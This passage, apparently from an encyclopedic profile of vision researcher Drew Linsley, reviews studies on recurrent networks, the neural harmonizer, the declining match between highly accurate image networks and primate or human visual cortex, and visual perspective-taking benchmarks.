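These are much better matches than the thesis models achieved with rooms, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The recurrent networks had difficulty with the same images as people more often than did the feedforward networks that also solved the tasks. This is the best evidence in the two Pathfinder studies that people use recurrence for such problems. On Pathfinder, the network without top-down feedback matched people slightly better than the full network, so the human data are no evidence that top-down feedback helps with tracing curves.

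Kim had moved to DeepMind in London by the time the final version appeared. He still listed that affiliation in 2021, when he and Linsley published together on tracking moving objects.

### Tracking identical dots

Linsley and Girik Malik of Northeastern University led the study *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021). They and their colleagues showed people and networks a dot moving among identical dots and asked whether it reached a goal. Since the dots look the same and sometimes cross, an observer can't find the target again by its appearance. Most standard video networks matched people on short clips with the number of dots they had trained on. They did worse when the number changed, and far worse on clips twice as long. A recurrent circuit, based partly on earlier models of motion perception by co-author Ennio Mingolla, matched people on every version. It also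 made errors very similar to those of 90 further participants. Its attention followed the target until the target crossed another dot, and then followed both. Adding the circuit to a leading tracker for natural video raised the tracker's score on one large benchmark from 86.7 to 87.5, the best at the time. On another benchmark the score barely changed, from 72.3 to 72.2, but the combined tracker performed better when the researchers inverted the colours or hid parts of the picture.

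### The case for recurrence

Large enough feedforward networks could solve Pathfinder from the start. The 50-layer ResNet failed on the longest curves in 2018 but later solved them in the study with Kim, with a different training routine and far fewer images. It also failed on the letters at first, but succeeded with four times as much data. So neither task strictly requires recurrence.

In 2021, Linsley and colleagues reported that leading vision transformers still struggled with Pathfinder, although transformers might seem well suited to joining distant dots because they let every part of an input interact with every other part. The transformer in their own study also fell behind people on the longer tracking clips. These results don't show that transformers can't learn such tasks. The researchers deliberately limited the training data, and larger feedforward networks have succeeded on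 Pathfinder, which is a reason to expect that other designs can too.

The argument for recurrence therefore rests on economy and on the match with people. However, training a recurrent network over many steps takes a lot of memory, which limited the team to sequences of eight frames for the natural videos. The match with people is harder to dismiss, since a transformer that solved every Pathfinder image would still be a poor model of human vision if different images were difficult for it than for people. Serre still thinks the design of networks matters. The title of his February 2025 talk begins *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures* and goes on to name the data and the training, which Linsley had begun to change with ClickMe.

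## The turn to human-aligned vision models

In 2018, training on ClickMe maps made one network both more accurate and more like people. But almost nobody trains networks on such maps, and by 2022 the best networks had become far more accurate through larger size and more data alone. Linsley and his colleagues wanted to know whether this progress had also brought networks closer to human vision.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared 84 networks with people and found that the most accurate ones matched people less well than some older ones did. Linsley shared first authorship with Ivan Felipe Rodriguez and Thomas Fel, then a doctoral student of Serre's in Toulouse.

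### Comparing 84 networks with people

The team split a visual strategy into where the important features are and how an observer turns them into a decision. For the first part, they used human importance maps from ClickMe and Clicktionary. They calculated each network's map from how sensitive its decision was to each pixel, and took the rank correlation between the human and network maps. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the ClickMe maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means a network agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

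The best network on the ClickMe maps, DenseNet121, reached only 38%. ConvNext, the most accurate on ImageNet at 85.8%, scored 22% on the maps, no better than BagNet33, whose ImageNet accuracy is only 63%. The pattern was similar on Clicktionary. As a control, the team scored the average of all ClickMe maps, which mostly marks the middle of the picture. Only half of the networks did better than this average map.

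In the second part, 199 people saw pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. The networks did the same task. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of these pixels were visible, and a weak network, BagNet33, again matched people most closely.

The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than it looks in the graphs. The team drew the trade-off as a frontier through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Such a frontier slopes downward by definition, so its slope isn't evidence that alignment falls as accuracy rises. The low alignment scores of the most accurate networks are better evidence, but they depend on how the researchers calculated the networks' importance maps. In the first Clicktionary study, one network's score had varied greatly with the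 method, and the 2022 study used the kind of method that gave the lower score. The animal test avoids this problem because it doesn't need importance maps from the networks.

Fel and his colleagues considered two explanations. Networks may have had to use different features from people to outperform them on ImageNet. But some ImageNet labels are wrong, so the networks may equally have learned shortcuts, which are cues that happen to appear with a label in this dataset. For example, one network recognised a hare partly by the grass behind it, while people looked at its head.

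### The neural harmonizer

The 2018 method had required special attention modules. The neural harmonizer works with any network whose importance map can be calculated from its gradients, and it leaves the design unchanged. It adds a penalty during training when the network's map differs from the human one:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+} - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+} \right\|_2 + L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

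- $g$ is the network's importance map for a picture, and $\phi$ is the human map.
- $P_i$ makes a series of smaller, blurrier copies of a map, so that the two have to agree in outline as well as in detail.
- $z$ rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- The plus sign keeps the values above average and sets the rest to zero, which limits the comparison to the regions that matter most.
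- $L_{\text{label}}$ is the penalty for wrong labels, as in the 2018 method.
- The last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$, a common precaution in training.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the first and last terms count.

Because $g$ depends on the network's weights, training can adjust those weights to make the map look more human. The first term applies only to pictures that have a ClickMe map.

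The team trained versions of four well-known designs this way. A vision transformer gained the most, with its alignment rising from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy on ImageNet improving by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNet-B0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did no better than their published scores when trained on the same schedule without the harmonizer. The researchers did not run this comparison for the transformer, so part of its gain in accuracy may have come from the schedule.

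The animal test is more convincing than the match with ClickMe maps because the networks had not been trained to make decisions as people do. Even so, the harmonized transformer's decisions on the test were much closer to people's.

Fel came to the project from explainability, the study of how to make a network's decisions understandable. His doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, defended in July 2024, includes several new ways of calculating importance maps. One halved the computing time, and another had formal guarantees. When he tested such maps with users, they helped people spot a network's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. He saw two possible reasons. Networks might reason too differently from people for any map to make sense, or the maps might be inadequate because they showed where a network finds its evidence but not what it finds there. The harmonizer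 addresses the first problem. For the second, he developed CRAFT, which extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters. In the thesis, he thanked Linsley as an exceptional mentor during his time at Brown.

### Neurons in inferotemporal cortex

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) next tested whether the same thing had happened with the brain. They first looked at scores on Brain-Score, a public website that ranks models by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. Among 104 networks, the more accurate ones tended to predict neurons' responses less well across three sets of recordings from inferotemporal cortex.

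To find out why, they used recordings from Margaret Livingstone's group at Harvard Medical School. Michael Arcaro, Livingstone and a colleague had implanted electrodes in two monkeys, in parts of inferotemporal cortex that respond strongly to faces. Each monkey looked at a fixed dot while a photograph flashed repeatedly for 200 milliseconds, each time in a new position. One monkey saw each photograph in 256 positions and the other in 49. The responses form a map of which parts of the photograph drove the neurons. The data cover 95 neurons and 14 photographs per monkey.

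Linsley and his colleagues cut the photographs into matching patches, fitted 135 networks to the neurons in the usual way, and kept each network's best layer. The best achievable fit fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, in both monkeys. A small ConvNext with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. Training on more data made no difference, nor did learning from unlabelled pictures or training to resist images altered to fool the network.

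The maps suggest that highly accurate networks went wrong because their best-fitting units often responded to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings that usually go with a face. Six harmonized networks predicted the neurons better than any of the 135 others in all three sets of recordings, but they still explained only 50–60% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

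Many vision scientists had taken the link between accuracy and neural fit, which Linsley's thesis had repeated, as a sign that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. The new results challenge that idea less than they challenge the hope that better recognition would keep producing better models of the brain. The brain may well have evolved to recognise objects, but networks can evidently solve ImageNet in ways the brain doesn't use, and once they do, higher scores are no longer evidence about how the brain works.

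The main weakness is the choice of neurons, because faces are not an ImageNet category and cells chosen for responding to faces may not be typical. The researchers replied that the Brain-Score recordings, from cells that respond to objects, showed the same decline. That is a fair answer, though 28 photographs are still very few.

### What Linsley blames

In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues argued that deep networks are poor models of human vision, and that scientists might need to move on from them. Linsley and Serre agreed about the problem but disagreed about the remedy. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), they blamed the pictures a network learns from, which they called the "data diet", and the objective, which determines what training rewards. Their main evidence was the harmonizer, which had changed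 the objective but not the architecture.

This shows that existing architectures can learn to see more as people do. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, since a different design might have got there with less help. The harmonizer is also an odd model for the future, because no child learns to see by copying maps of what other people find important. Linsley and Serre treated it as a stopgap, and proposed:

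- computer-generated scenes with depth and movement, which could supply far more data than the small collections of video from head-mounted cameras that others had tried;
- slow feature analysis, which rewards a network for finding features that change slowly while the image changes quickly, as the identity of an object does when someone walks around it;
- predictive coding, in which a network learns by predicting its next input.

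In their reply to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues accepted that deep networks will be important for modelling human vision, so the two sides are closer than the first exchange suggests.

In the 2025 article with Pinyuan Feng, Linsley and colleagues found that networks' Brain-Score results for inferotemporal cortex rose with ImageNet accuracy until the networks reached about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the scores fell. They then tested hundreds of networks from a standard public library on a version of ImageNet that others had carefully checked against human performance, and found that 111 were as accurate as people and four were better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a lightweight network from 2019.

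They also looked for design choices that might explain the differences. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match to neurons. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they examined made a difference, including size, depth, architecture and training data. This counts against the hope that the next large model will solve the problem. It also counts against Linsley's own explanation, because the kinds of data and training then in use did not account for the differences either. He answers that these all shared the same flaw, because every network had learned from still images collected from the internet.

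The article also marks a change in his view of recurrence. The network at the peak on Brain-Score was recurrent, and Linsley still regarded feedback as useful, especially for small datasets. But he conceded that recurrent networks are hard to enlarge, and suggested that a less constrained network might learn the same strategies from the right data and objective. He proposed a large-scale search in which networks move through realistic simulated scenes while researchers vary the training objective. Researchers might still need to build in some features of the brain, such as its random noise and the orderly layout of its cells.

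### Perspective taking

Linsley gives visual perspective taking, the ability to work out what someone else can see, as an example of something that photographs fail to teach. Children acquire it before about age ten. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested it with realistic scenes reconstructed from video, each containing a green camera and a red ball. One task is to judge which of the two is nearer to the viewer, and another, using the same images, is to judge whether the camera could "see" the ball. In a third task, the camera and ball move in small steps past an obstacle, so that the ball leaves the camera's view and returns.

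| Task | People | Networks with only a simple readout trained | Networks trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is nearer | 74.73% | 15 matched people, 3 beat them | 97% of them beat people |
| Whether the camera sees the ball | 86.82% | Best: 53.82% | Four matched people |
| The same question as the objects move | 87% | – | Best: 66%, after training on the second task |

The team also prompted three commercial models with the instructions and examples that people had received. On the second task, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52% and Claude 3 scored 50%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

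In the third and most revealing task, networks that had learned the second task located the camera and the ball correctly, but seem to have relied on their sizes and positions. People probably trace the line of sight, which still works when the objects move. Only three people took the third task, so the human score is rough. The results support the claim that networks pick up depth from still photographs without learning perspective taking, but they don't show whether the richer data Linsley wants would help.

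*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, provides more direct evidence on that question. It tested VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of pictures taken from different places in the same scene to predict where the camera was and how far away each surface is. The task was to find the odd one out among three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of another object. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. DINOv2, a leading network trained on single images, scored 28.5%.

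VGGT was not trained on this task. It also tended to be less confident on trials that people got wrong, and to need more of its layers to reach an answer on trials that took people longer. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the improvement came from what it learned beyond DINOv2. This is close to what Linsley had predicted would come from better data and a better objective.

Some of the gap between VGGT and DINOv2 may come from how Bonnen and his colleagues obtained the models' answers. VGGT processed the pictures in pairs, while DINOv2 processed each picture separately and the researchers then measured how similar the results were. VGGT was also trained on measured depths and camera positions, in a form that no infant receives. And recognising a shape from two angles is a different skill from judging what another observer can see. The study makes Linsley's proposal more plausible, but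 nobody has yet shown that multi-view training solves the 3D-PC.

### Does alignment really fall?

Much of the disagreement about the trade-off comes from the use of different measures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* distinguishes measures that compare the inner workings of networks and brains from measures that compare behaviour image by image. Linsley's results for neurons use the first kind. On the second kind, networks have often become more human as they improved. Linsley and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and added that fewer mistakes explain only part of the gain, since the pattern of the remaining errors has also become more human.

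The two findings are compatible. A network may fail on the same blurred or cluttered pictures as people because those pictures contain little information, even if it uses different features on the clear ones. Together, the findings show that accurate networks are less like people in the features they use but more like people in many of their decisions, so it is too simple to call them less human overall.

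The best independent test of scale is by Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, who evaluated more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions in 2024. As networks grew, their match with behaviour kept rising, while their match with neurons levelled off. This is enough to support Linsley's main point, that better AI no longer brings better models of the brain, but not the stronger claim in the title of the 2023 study, that networks are "evolving into worse models". The 2025 abstract more carefully describes alignment as levelling off and in some cases worsening.

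Human brain data show a similar pattern. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), the base and large versions of DINOv2 each explained 15% of the variation in responses of the visual cortex, and the giant version explained 10%. Three sizes of EfficientNet explained 18%, 19% and 17%, so size made little difference. The study's main result also favours Linsley's remedy, because a network that learned to predict what it would see after the next eye movement came to match human visual cortex well.

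Even measures of the same kind can give different results. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differed when researchers used them to design images that would control the firing of monkeys' neurons. A fitted prediction score, the measure behind Linsley's neural results, can therefore miss important differences. It might hide a further decline or an improvement in the newest networks, which only more demanding tests like this one can reveal.

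Other groups have found ways to make networks more humanlike without ClickMe. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, the team trained a teacher network on a small number of people's judgements of which pictures are alike. The teacher then generated a large set of artificial judgements, which the team used to train other networks. Those networks matched people better and handled unfamiliar pictures better than before. This method avoids a practical limit of the harmonizer, which needs a human map for every picture it learns from.

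### Recent work

Linsley's most recent major statement on the subject is the 2025 article, which appeared in print in 2026. On his Brown University site, he lists perspective taking, visual reasoning, and better data and objectives among his current projects, along with a newer interest in how the brain simulates scenes and forms mental images. According to NSF, the Brown researchers behind ClickMe have also begun training networks to match both what people decide and how long they take to decide. Linsley has made no known public statement on AI risk or governance.
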